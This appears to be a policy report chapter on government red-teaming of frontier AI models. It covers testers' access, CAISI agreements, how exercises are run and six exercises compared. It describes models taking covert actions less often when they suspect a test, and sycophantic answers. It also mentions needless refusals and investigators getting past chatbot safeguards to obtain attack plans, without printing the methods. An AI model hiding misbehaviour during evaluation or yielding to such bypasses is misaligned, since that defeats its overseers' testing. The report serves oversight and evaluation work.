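| Ordinary account | Whether the released product gives way to a customer who attacks it | Unreleased models, and any ability that the safeguards conceal |
| Early version | Faults that the developer can still fix before release | The effect of later changes |
| Safeguards reduced or removed | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | How hard it is to get past the safeguards |
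| Records of the developer's own tests | What the company tried, how hard it tried and what it found | Anything the company didn't test or write down |
| White-box access | What happens inside the model, and what a thief could do with its weights | Whether the company follows its own safety rules |
| A place inside the company | How staff train, use and protect models from day to day | Whatever staff keep from the testers |

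White-box access lets testers see a model's weights and internal workings, while black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. A programme doesn't have to gain each level of access in order. When a company publishes a model's weights, everybody gets white-box access to it, but the company's test records stay private.

Testing an early version of a model is worthwhile only if that version is close to the one customers will get. If the developer retrains the model after testing, the results apply to a version that customers will not use. Testers should therefore ask the developer for a list of changes between the version they tested and the released one.

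Companies can easily hand over test records, which can save weeks of repeated work, but they can just as easily choose which ones to share. A company that ran four tests and shared only the three reassuring ones would give a false impression even though every document was genuine. A request for records should cover failed and abandoned tests, along with details such as time limits and the number of attempts.

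A pilot exercise in early 2026 combined several levels of access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. METR also stated that, except where the report noted it, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Government testers could easily include a similar statement in their own reports, so that readers would know whether the missing material would have changed the result without the material being revealed.

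### Why testers need two versions of a model

Testers need to turn off a model's safeguards to measure its capabilities. Suppose they give a model 100 hacking tasks with its safeguards on, and it refuses 70, fails 25 and completes five. Its score is 5%, but its ability could be anywhere between 5% and 75%, because nobody knows how it would have done on the tasks it refused. If a version without safeguards then completes 60, the model is dangerous if misused, and the public is relying on the safeguards to prevent that.

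A test of safeguards needs to run with the safeguards on and set up as they will be for customers. Some safeguards sit outside the model, such as a filter that screens answers or a monitoring team that bans suspicious accounts. If a developer copies only the model onto an isolated government network, those safeguards will be missing, and a jailbreak that works there might fail against the real product. If the company sets its filters more strictly for testers than for the public, the test could instead miss jailbreaks that work on the public version.

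Developers may create the unguarded version by training the model further to remove refusals, which can change its other abilities. Testers can check for this by giving both versions harmless programming tasks of similar difficulty. If the unguarded version does noticeably worse, its hacking score is probably too low as well.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI's first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, signed in August 2024, provided for access to major new models before and after release. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated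 MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. The total appears to include work on models already on sale, so it is not a count of pre-release red-team exercises. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests CAISI can run proper capability tests.

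Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. This lets CAISI use nuclear or intelligence expertise without each agency making its own deal with each company. The agreements also support testing in classified settings. Nextgov/FCW reported that the models would undergo this testing, but NIST described it only as possible.

NIST has published this outline and the companies' names. It has not said how long before release testers receive a model, whether they can see its weights, who keeps any copies, what a company must do about a serious finding, or whether CAISI may publish a result that the developer dislikes. Without those terms, outsiders can't tell whether an agreement gives CAISI a thorough look at every major model or lets the company choose a few convenient occasions for testing. The White House's unpublished framework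 has the same drawback, since only a select group of companies would know its details, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

### The argument against black-box testing

In 2024 Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outsiders who can only send queries will miss faults that deeper access would reveal. A black-box tester looking for a jailbreak has to find one by trial and error, while a white-box tester can calculate how each small change to a prompt would affect the chance of a forbidden answer, make the most promising change and repeat. White-box testers can also train the model on a few examples to see whether it has an ability it seemed to lack, and search its internal states for the cause of a fault. Casper and colleagues also called for "outside-the-box"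 access to material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Testing with more than black-box access may exaggerate the danger from a released product whose weights remain secret, because most criminals have only black-box access themselves. This concern doesn't apply to a model that a foreign state might steal, or to models that behave differently under test, a problem that has become more pressing since 2024.

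Researchers call this behaviour evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it took covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. Removing passages in which the model speculated that it was in a test raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. A team limited to standard black-box queries could not have run the experiment, because it could not have edited the model's reasoning.

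Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough either, because the model may be aware that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness in the internal states of its Mythos Preview model at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. A newer technique, which turns internal states into written descriptions, detected signs of awareness 16% of the time when the model had never mentioned it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to awareness in two models, some forms of misbehaviour increased.

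Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able, at minimum, to read a model's raw chains of thought, examine its internal states, train it further, and test versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness that it is being evaluated, outside evaluators should be able to do so too. More generally, they should get the same access as the developer's own testers unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Governments could put these rules into guidance under the EU's AI Act or into purchasing standards for high-stakes uses.

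Apollo Research tests models for developers and would benefit from such rules. The most striking findings about internal states came from Anthropic's own staff, who know the model and have their own tools. An outside team with the same access for 30 days might find much less, and methods for reading internal states can mislead. The o3 experiment is harder to dismiss, because the researchers changed only the model's reasoning and its behaviour changed as a result.

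Black-box access is enough to test whether a public product's safeguards hold against ordinary customers, but not to determine whether a model would deceive its operators. The most practical proposal is to give government testers the same access as a company's internal testers, because officials then don't need to know in advance which tools the company has. They can ask what its staff used and request the same.

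### Evaluators inside the company

Even with good access, a visiting team sees a model only at times the company has chosen. To remedy this, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access much like an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the processes that train them. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that the access will be permanent.

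This is closer to auditing than to red teaming, but it could make red teaming much better. For example, an evaluator working at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in could have known that the company had resumed training after the earlier exploits, and could have told a red team where to look. Attacking the training systems themselves would still be a separate exercise.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. But bank supervisors work for the state and have legal power to demand records and order changes. Evaluators invited by a company have neither power, and the company can end the arrangement. Long placements also encourage sympathy with the staff being supervised, which is one reason American bank regulators rotate their examiners.

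In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk had both responded favourably to the plan but had not committed their companies to it. In his November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Embedded evaluators can provide evidence for that decision, but only a government can require developers to hold a model back.

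Officials could place government evaluators at the companies instead of independent ones, but CAISI has few staff to spare. Placing three at each of the five companies with testing agreements would take 15 people, as many as all the special technical appointments in Obernolte's bill. It would take fewer government staff to keep the independent evaluators and give them a legal right to report serious incidents directly to CAISI, without the company's approval.

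### What developers fear

A developer that shares an unreleased model risks having its weights copied. Anyone who copied them could run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer could never recall the copies. A leaked test report is less serious but could still give a criminal a working jailbreak or reveal the company's plans to a rival. The Federation of American Scientists memo on Order 14409 warns that each additional user of an early model adds to the risk of a leak, and the same is true of each additional agency.

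Testers are one weak point, and the AI companies' own security may be another. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, told The Guardian that the companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If Irving is right, a well-guarded government site may be safer than the company that supplied the model, but it would still give attackers one more place to break into.

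The simplest way to protect a model's weights is to leave them with the developer. Casper and colleagues described "de facto" white-box access, in which testers can run any analysis on a model but can't copy its weights. Apollo Research likewise expects sensitive tests to take place in protected, isolated environments. However, a developer hosting the test may be able to watch it, and could learn the questions or adjust the model to them.

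This drawback is decisive for classified tests. The government can't put secret weapons data on a company's ordinary servers, and the company doesn't want its most valuable model on a government network. Either a copy of the model goes to a classified site, or cleared staff build a sealed system on the company's premises. For tests that use no secret information, the model can stay with the developer. When a copy has to leave the developer, the agency should name everyone with access to it, log each use and confirm in writing that it has deleted the copy.

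The law also gives developers some protection. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential business information without authority, and freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold such information from the public. Contracts need to impose a matching duty of confidentiality on contractors. A developer that gives its model to an FFRDC should expect the sponsoring agency to learn about the work, because FFRDCs must fully disclose their activities to their sponsors.

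Companies have recent reason to fear delay. In late June 2026, about three weeks after Trump signed the voluntary order, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed to release the model in stages. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, warned that restricting access to the best American models would endanger the country's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

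No public evidence links the request to a CAISI test. Still, a company deciding whether to hand over a model early will wonder whether officials might use the results to delay its launch. Unlike a general assurance that testing will be quick, a fixed end date would address this concern, especially if the agreement also specified what kind of finding could justify asking for more time.

### Legal protection for outside testers

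Unlike CAISI's testers, many academics, journalists and independent security researchers test models without the developer's permission. Governments and companies both benefit from what they find, but the terms of service for AI products commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a researcher who tests a jailbreak may lose their account or be threatened with legal action.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for the research. Because a criminal could pretend to be a researcher, the paper suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet applicants, or that companies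 could offer a transparent way to appeal against a suspension. Companies already had access schemes for researchers they chose, but these schemes allowed them to leave out their critics.

American law protects such researchers only in part. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and testing a chatbot for racial bias may not count as security research. In October 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI researchers from the rules against bypassing digital locks. It concluded that their difficulties came mainly from other causes, such as companies' terms of access. That reasoning supports the case for a safe harbour, since a copyright exemption wouldn't restore a suspended account.

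Sinha and colleagues suggest adapting coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a practice from older branches of security in which the finder reports a flaw privately and gives the owner time to fix it before publication. They would allow more time for AI flaws, because many have no patch and can affect several companies' products at once.

A developer's permission doesn't remove every legal risk for testers. METR works with developers' consent, but the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into escaped agents still covers it. A safe harbour should protect testers who break a product's safeguards, but not those who damage a third party's computers. This limit would give testers a strong reason to isolate their experiments.

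Government teams may also need legal protection if they test covertly from ordinary accounts. The federal computer-crime law exempts authorised work by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies, which would cover the NSA. CAISI is neither, so its legal position would be stronger if its agreements allowed unannounced tests. Congress could protect both CAISI and independent researchers with a single provision.

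### Whether Britain has to wait

Foreign governments also want early access. Since 2023, leading developers have voluntarily let Britain's AI Security Institute test models before release. On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

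The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The administration official said the aim was to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and that this policy applied to every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK institute and limited access to a group of American organisations. The company said it was working with the government to extend access to other partners, including international ones, as quickly as possible.

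Butcher calls the request an order, but the other accounts do not. Anthropic had good reason to comply even with a request, since the government had blocked it earlier that year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the restriction after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. American developers could again give the institute early access, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the news rested on the Telegraph's account. The reports don't make clear whether American agencies still test first or the two countries now test at the same time.

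The American position has merit because if a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, the government has an interest in fixing its own systems before more people have the model. A second testing site also adds some risk of a leak. But delaying British access has drawbacks for the United States too, because the British institute is far better funded than CAISI, and a separate team using different methods may find faults that the Americans missed. If American agencies used all 30 days allowed under Order 14409 and the company then released the model, Britain would have no time to test it beforehand.

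Testing in parallel would address most of the American concern. Both teams could start on the same day under the same security rules, and the British team could withhold any finding about a flaw in American systems until the responsible agency had fixed it.

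## Running an exercise against a model

Once testers have access to a model, someone has to plan the attack and decide what counts as success. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) sets out 15 steps: five to prepare, five to attack and keep records, and five to analyse the results, report them and follow up on repairs. The guide is for companies that build or supply AI systems, but a government team can follow most of it. Suppose, for example, that a benefits agency has a chatbot that answers questions from the public and can look up a claimant's file.

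### Recruiting testers

The guide builds the team around an "attack planner" who needs to know both AI attacks and ordinary computer security. The planner should be independent of the manager in charge of the system, who might steer the team away from weak spots to meet a release date. The manager still supplies information about the system and later organises the repairs. The team also includes experts in the system's subject. For a healthcare product these might be doctors, pharmacists and lawyers, and the benefits agency would want an experienced caseworker and someone who investigates false claims.

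A team whose members all have the same background tends to find one kind of fault. Security engineers might find thirty ways to extract a claimant's file and never notice that the chatbot gives disabled claimants the wrong advice. Organisers can catch this early by sorting the first day's findings by type and looking for gaps.

If a public contest awards points for each success, a tester who finds one trick that works has an incentive to repeat it with slightly different wording. The records will then show many successes, most of them nearly identical and from a few people. Organisers can discourage this by giving points only for the first example of each fault. They can also ask testers how they worked. In its 2024 pilot, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), NIST used a questionnaire to ask red teamers whether they had started with a strategy and whether they had needed to change it.

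If the agency hires an outside firm, the Japanese guide recommends a contract that covers confidentiality and security, bans subcontracting and allows audits. The contract can also settle who is liable if the exercise causes damage.

### Setting the rules of engagement

The team can attack the live system, a copy set up for testing, or a version still in development. Attacks on the live system give the most realistic results, but they can slow the service for real users and, if the system learns from its conversations, make it worse. A copy is safer, though its filters or data may differ from the live system's. The benefits agency should probably test a copy filled with invented claimant records, then try a few of the successful attacks on the live chatbot using test accounts.

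Before the first attack, the team and the system's owner agree on when to stop, whom to call and how to restore the service if something breaks. They also need a plan in case a real attacker strikes during the exercise, because security staff who know about the exercise may assume that any strange activity is part of it. A list of the testers' accounts and working hours would let the staff check.

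An exercise can set off so many alerts that the guide lets the team ask for some to be switched off. This keeps the monitoring staff from being overwhelmed, but then the exercise can't show whether they would have noticed the attack. Afterwards the owner has to turn the alerts back on and delete the testers' accounts, or the exercise will leave the system less secure.

If testers find a critical flaw, they should tell the owner at once instead of saving it for the final report.

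### Writing scenarios

A threat model identifies the attacker and the harm, and the team then turns it into instructions that testers can follow. The Japanese guide does this in two stages. A risk scenario describes what could go wrong in this system and how much damage it would do. An attack scenario sets out where the attacker gets in, which version of the system the team will attack and how the attack proceeds.

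Each attack scenario covers three questions. For the benefits chatbot, they might be:

1. Can a request for another person's file get past the filters that screen incoming messages?
2. If it reaches the model, does the model produce the file?
3. If it does, do later checks stop the answer before the attacker sees it?

A team that tested only the model would answer the second question and might report a leak that the later checks would have blocked. It could also miss a leak caused by the surrounding software.

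The guide lists seven subjects that the scenarios must address: toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended uses, privacy, security, and robustness. The team then ranks the scenarios and drops any that would be unethical or illegal to carry out. The report should still describe the high-risk scenarios that the team dropped, so that readers don't assume the system was tested on them and passed.

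Vague scenarios make it hard for graders to decide whether an attack worked. Two graders could interpret "Make the chatbot treat people unfairly" differently, but they could agree on whether a tester had managed to "get the chatbot to give two claimants different advice when only their nationality differs, and nationality has no bearing on the claim". ARIA dealt with this by writing "test packets" in advance. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes them as a proxy for a model's guardrail specifications, and NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation* told testers to study the packets' definitions of safe and unsafe behaviour before they began.

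### Attacking

The Japanese guide recommends attacking in three rounds. The team first tries a wide range of known attacks on the model, without regard to any scenario, to see which kinds work. It then adapts the successful ones to the scenarios. Finally, it uses the adapted attacks against the whole system and adjusts them based on how the system responds.

Automated tools suit the first round because they can run many known attacks quickly and repeat them exactly. They can't respond to a surprising answer, so people do most of the later work. AI agents can also invent attacks if the team gives them a goal, and they sometimes find routes that experts have missed. The guide, which dates from March 2025, treats agents as a supplement to experts. Agents have improved so much since then that an exercise today could give them more of the work.

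Language models can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that fails once may work later. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an attack that works 5% of the time, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success, and it takes 59 to reach 95%. The guide therefore tells teams to decide in advance how many times to run each attack and what will count as success. Otherwise, the owner may try to reproduce a reported attack, see it fail once and wrongly conclude there is no problem.

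### Recording and grading

The team should save every log from its automated tools. For manual attacks, the guide suggests routing the testers' traffic through a program that captures each prompt, and taking screenshots of successful attacks. The owner can then use these records to repeat an attack and check whether a repair worked.

Testers naturally want to save only their successes, but the success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. A hundred successes is a rate of 50% if there were 200 attempts, but only 0.5% if there were 20,000. ARIA asked red teamers how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. These figures are useful as a check, but they depend on the tester's memory and on what the tester counts as a success.

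For that reason, ARIA also gave the conversations to separate graders. NIST trained these graders, had them apply a common set of questions, gave them feedback to make their judgements more consistent, and checked the quality of the results. The pilot's final report (NIST, 2025) contains 964 risk judgements by four graders, drawn from the pilot's 508 graded conversations. Before calibration, the judgements on whether an application had broken its rules were as follows:

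| Judgement | Number |
|---|---|
| Rule broken | 185 |
| Rule not broken | 445 |
| Unable to determine | 111 |
| No judgement, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 |

The graders could not decide in 15% of the cases where they faced the question of whether there was a violation. The violation rate is 29% without those cases and 25% if they count as non-violations. A separate set of 267 calibrated judgements has 49 violations, or 18%. The two sets may cover different conversations, so calibration may not explain the whole difference. An agency could report any of these three rates from the same pilot, so it should choose its counting rule before it sees the results. These figures cover all of ARIA's testing, including ordinary use, so none of them is a success rate for red teaming.

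Grading can also limit the size of an exercise. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* says that judges at a 2024 DEF CON contest worked through the weekend to assess every report by hand, and that what counts as a failure or harm is often subjective. A spring 2025 contest for Britain's AI Security Institute drew 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in about a month, according to its host, Gray Swan (2025), and about one in 29 succeeded. Grading every attempt by hand, at one minute each, would have taken 30,000 hours. At this scale organisers need automated scoring, with people checking a random sample of both successes and failures.

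### Checking that a success is real

Automated tools often report successes that aren't real, so the Japanese guide says experts should check each promising attack by hand. Even an answer that clearly breaks the rules may be harmless because it is wrong. If the benefits chatbot prints a claimant's address, somebody has to compare it with the file, because a made-up address is an accuracy problem rather than a leak.

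The guide lets a team choose whether to show that an attack might work, collect evidence that it probably would, or carry it out. The benefits agency can carry out the attack because the claimants in its test copy are invented. A team that gets instructions for a weapon from a chatbot can't safely follow them, so it has to rely on experts to judge whether they would work.

### Six exercises compared

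Governments have run or supported several exercises that differ mainly in who attacked and what the developers knew.

| Exercise | Testers | Targets | What this design can find that others may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, August 2023 | 2,244 people at a hacker conference | Eight models | Faults that ordinary conversation can trigger |
| ARIA, autumn 2024 | 457 adults enrolled from across the United States | Three models | Broken rules in everyday tasks, including needless refusals |
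| CAMLIS, October 2024 | A few dozen, chosen for their scores in ARIA | Systems from four owners | Faults in complete products that take skill and teamwork to find |
| Singapore, late 2024 | 54 experts, then more than 300 people online | Four models | Bias that only people who know the culture would recognise |
| Pentagon medical tests | More than 200 clinicians and health analysts | Three models | Wrong medical answers that would convince a layperson |
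| GAO, spring 2026 | Federal investigators working covertly | Four public chatbots | What a malicious customer can get from the real product |

### DEF CON's crowd

The White House science office supported the 2023 DEF CON event. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, by Mislove (2023), an official in that office, calls it the first public assessment of its kind. The event used models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

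KQED's *Thousands of Hackers Just Tried to Break AI Chatbots at Def Con* (2023) describes how a contestant, Ben Bowman, got a chatbot to reveal a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret. Planted secrets like this make grading easy, because the number either appears in the answer or it doesn't. Many other challenges, on subjects such as misinformation and human rights, needed more judgement to grade.

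The organisers counted more than 17,000 conversations over two and a half days, about eight per person with roughly ten messages in each, according to their summary reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The most useful finding was that successful attacks often looked like normal use. When people tell a model about themselves and their opinions, it may give them the answer they seem to want, so an innocent user can get a biased or false answer by accident. A small team of professionals looking for clever exploits could easily overlook this.

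The data are less useful for comparing companies. The conversations had no labels showing which company's model produced them. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied a model with additional layers of protection, so a difference in success rates could have reflected the kind of model each company supplied.

The 2024 contest set a harder task. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* says that participants had to find major flaws missing from the model card, a document that describes what a model should be able to do. This requirement gave them a reason to show a general weakness instead of collecting one-off jailbreaks.

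### ARIA's harmless scenarios

ARIA let the public attack AI systems without asking anyone to seek dangerous information. The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran the online red-teaming exercise with NIST in September and October 2024, and any American resident aged 18 or over could enrol. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants tried to make three language models fail in three scenarios.

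- **Television:** get the application to give away the plot of a series. The spoiler stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information.
- **Meals:** get it to suggest food that breaks the user's stated dietary needs. This stood in for faults in how AI adapts to individuals, such as harmful bias.
- **Travel:** get it to state false information with confidence, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu.

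An application could also fail by not providing information it should have, such as the names of other programmes an actor had appeared in. This rule was sensible because an application that refused every question would otherwise have had a perfect score.

Harmless scenarios are a limited test of safety because developers don't protect everything equally. A company may spend months training its model to refuse questions about weapons and no time on spoilers. A model that gives away the end of a series may still protect more serious secrets well, so ARIA is better evidence about how to run and grade a test than about how safe the models were.

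*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIST's wider pilot covered seven applications from five organisations. The pilot used red teaming, a fixed set of prompts and a "field test" in which people used the applications normally. NIST's report includes example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the greatest risk that an application's answers are invalid or unreliable.

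| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another. The three methods also used partly different questions, so small differences between their scores mean little. But the meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts and 3.39 under red teaming, so testers who relied on red teaming alone would have missed how badly it handled a short list of routine requests. The field test also provides information that an attack can't. NIST explains that it can show what content people encounter in regular use, how often an interaction helps or harms them, and whom it affects.

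### CAMLIS and the best scorers

ARIA's online exercise also served as a qualifying round. Its 30 highest scorers became the testers for a second exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024. This was a cheap way to find talent, and it brought in people an agency would not have found by looking at job titles. Kennedy and colleagues report 457 people in the first round, while *Red Teaming 2*, a participant's blog post, gives more than 500.

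Four owners of AI systems had applied to have their products tested. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the targets included Meta's Llama model, a video avatar generator from Synthesia, the AI platform Anote and a security system from Robust Intelligence. The testers worked in two teams and tried to produce failures in six risk categories taken from a NIST list. They also had to judge whether the list was useful for red teaming. Few exercises include this kind of review, though it adds little work because testers who have just spent two days using the categories know which ones are too vague.

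The Decoder reports that the teams found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards, though NIST never published the results. The participant's blog post describes people working together on chat, document search and video, which a lone tester with a standard set of prompts could not have covered. But the systems' owners had volunteered and the organisers had chosen among them, so the exercise can't show how products from less willing companies would have done.

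### Singapore's regional experts

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) used a crowd of participants for their cultural knowledge. In the first round, on November 5, 2024, it brought together specialists in culture, language and AI from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Japan's six-person team came from two universities, a national research institute, the country's AI Safety Institute and a deep-learning association, according to the University of Tokyo (2024). The four models were Aya, Claude, Llama and SEA-LION, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*.

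The participants first met in online workshops to choose which kinds of bias mattered most in their countries. Their choices included gender, national or regional identity, and a category combining race, religion and ethnicity (IMDA, 2025). Letting participants choose makes the scenarios more relevant, since a Vietnamese tester may easily recognise a stereotype about people from one province that an American tester would miss. It also makes countries harder to compare, because a high count in one country could mean that the models were more biased there or that its team had chosen an easier target.

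IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports that the experts produced more than 1,000 successful prompts in English and regional languages. From December 9 to 20, more than 300 people from seven of the nine countries tried online to elicit the same kinds of bias. A Straits Times article carried by Magzter reports that the models gave offensive answers in English and eight Asian languages.

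IMDA changed the topic of its challenge in 2026, when more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to make AI applications leak data (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026). Darshini Ramiah of IMDA said in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* that safeguards that look strong in English can fail in other languages. American agencies serve many people whose first language isn't English, so they also have reason to recruit testers who speak those languages.

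### The case for public red teaming

Kennedy and colleagues use the ARIA, CAMLIS and Singapore exercises to argue that governments should make public red teaming routine. They say that when companies test their own products, the testers are too alike, know too much about the product and look for the harms that the developer has already listed. They also say that standard lists of harms are too general for the places where people will use the product. A large and varied group of outsiders can help with both problems.

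They also argue that public exercises would help small companies that build products on other firms' models and can't afford a red team. If a public body runs the exercise, citizens have some say in which harms matter, so developers don't make that choice alone.

The Singapore exercise supports the argument about local knowledge well, because a company's central testing team is unlikely to know nine countries' stereotypes. There is less evidence that public exercises find more than a professional team would for the same money. Kennedy and colleagues report few results, and several of them, including staff of Humane Intelligence and IMDA, helped to organise the exercises. A fair comparison would give a professional team and a public one the same model, budget and graders, and then count the distinct faults each found.

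Public exercises are also unsuitable for some subjects. A government can't invite hundreds of strangers to look for ways to make a nerve agent, and most of them wouldn't know whether the model's answer was correct.

### The Pentagon's clinicians

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office used a crowd of clinicians and health analysts to test chatbots for military medicine. Humane Intelligence ran the exercise, and the office announced the results in January 2025. The participants compared three models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions, and reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

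A clinician reading a summary can notice that it leaves out a drug allergy. Most other testers would miss the omission because the summary reads well. Clinicians can also distinguish a clumsy phrase from an omission that might kill a patient.

The 800 findings are hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the testers made, how many findings were duplicates and how many were confirmed. That is about four per tester, and they could be hundreds of separate faults or a few common ones that nearly everybody noticed. The office planned to turn the results into benchmark data for judging future products. That would make good use of the clinicians' time, since a hospital can rerun a benchmark after every update but can't keep assembling 200 medical staff.

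### GAO's covert test

In all these exercises, the developers or organisers had agreed on the terms beforehand. GAO's investigators instead approached four public chatbots as a malicious customer might, and they didn't need the developers' consent because anyone could use the products. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, now plans hearings on AI risks (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*).

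GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes tests of AI platforms in two scenarios, a bombing with mass casualties and an attack on the electricity grid, which investigators chose after talking to experts. They selected ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most popular platforms as of April 2026 according to usage statistics. They then randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and identified them in the results only by letter.

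All four produced a feasible attack plan in less than 12 hours. Their safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around them with common methods. The investigators therefore tested the whole product as customers get it, and the companies had no chance to tighten their filters for the test.

GAO could not test the plans by carrying them out, so its investigators asked experts which parts they could safely check, then checked those through research, surveillance and interviews. One of the experts was the commander of a bomb squad in a large city's fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). These checks are much better than letting the testers grade their own results, but they show only that the plans were sound on paper. A person with no experience might still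 fail to carry them out, as the novices in the laboratory trial cited by CSIS gained little from having a model.

The plans contained existing information, and GAO saw the danger as the platforms' ability to assemble it within hours instead of weeks or months. Measuring the time saved would require a second team to plan the same attacks with only a search engine, and experts to grade both teams' plans without knowing which team had written which.

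GAO ran the test once on each platform, as ABC News points out. The investigators assigned scenarios at random, so they couldn't match each platform with the one where they expected it to do worst. But one run isn't enough to estimate how often a platform would fail, and the results can't be used to rank the four companies because no platform faced both scenarios. The results do show that a determined outsider could succeed against each platform, which is some evidence of how much earlier testing had achieved. Repeating each scenario several times on every platform would give a failure rate, but it would also produce more dangerous plans that GAO would have to keep secret.

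Because GAO worked from outside, it also had little information about why the safeguards failed. It could see that a platform had suspended an account, but not whether an automatic filter or a member of staff had noticed the activity, or how close the company had come to stopping it. An agency with access agreements could find this out from the developer's logs. It could run a covert test first, then give the developer the account names and times and go through the logs with the developer's engineers.

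## Running an exercise against a developer's systems and training process

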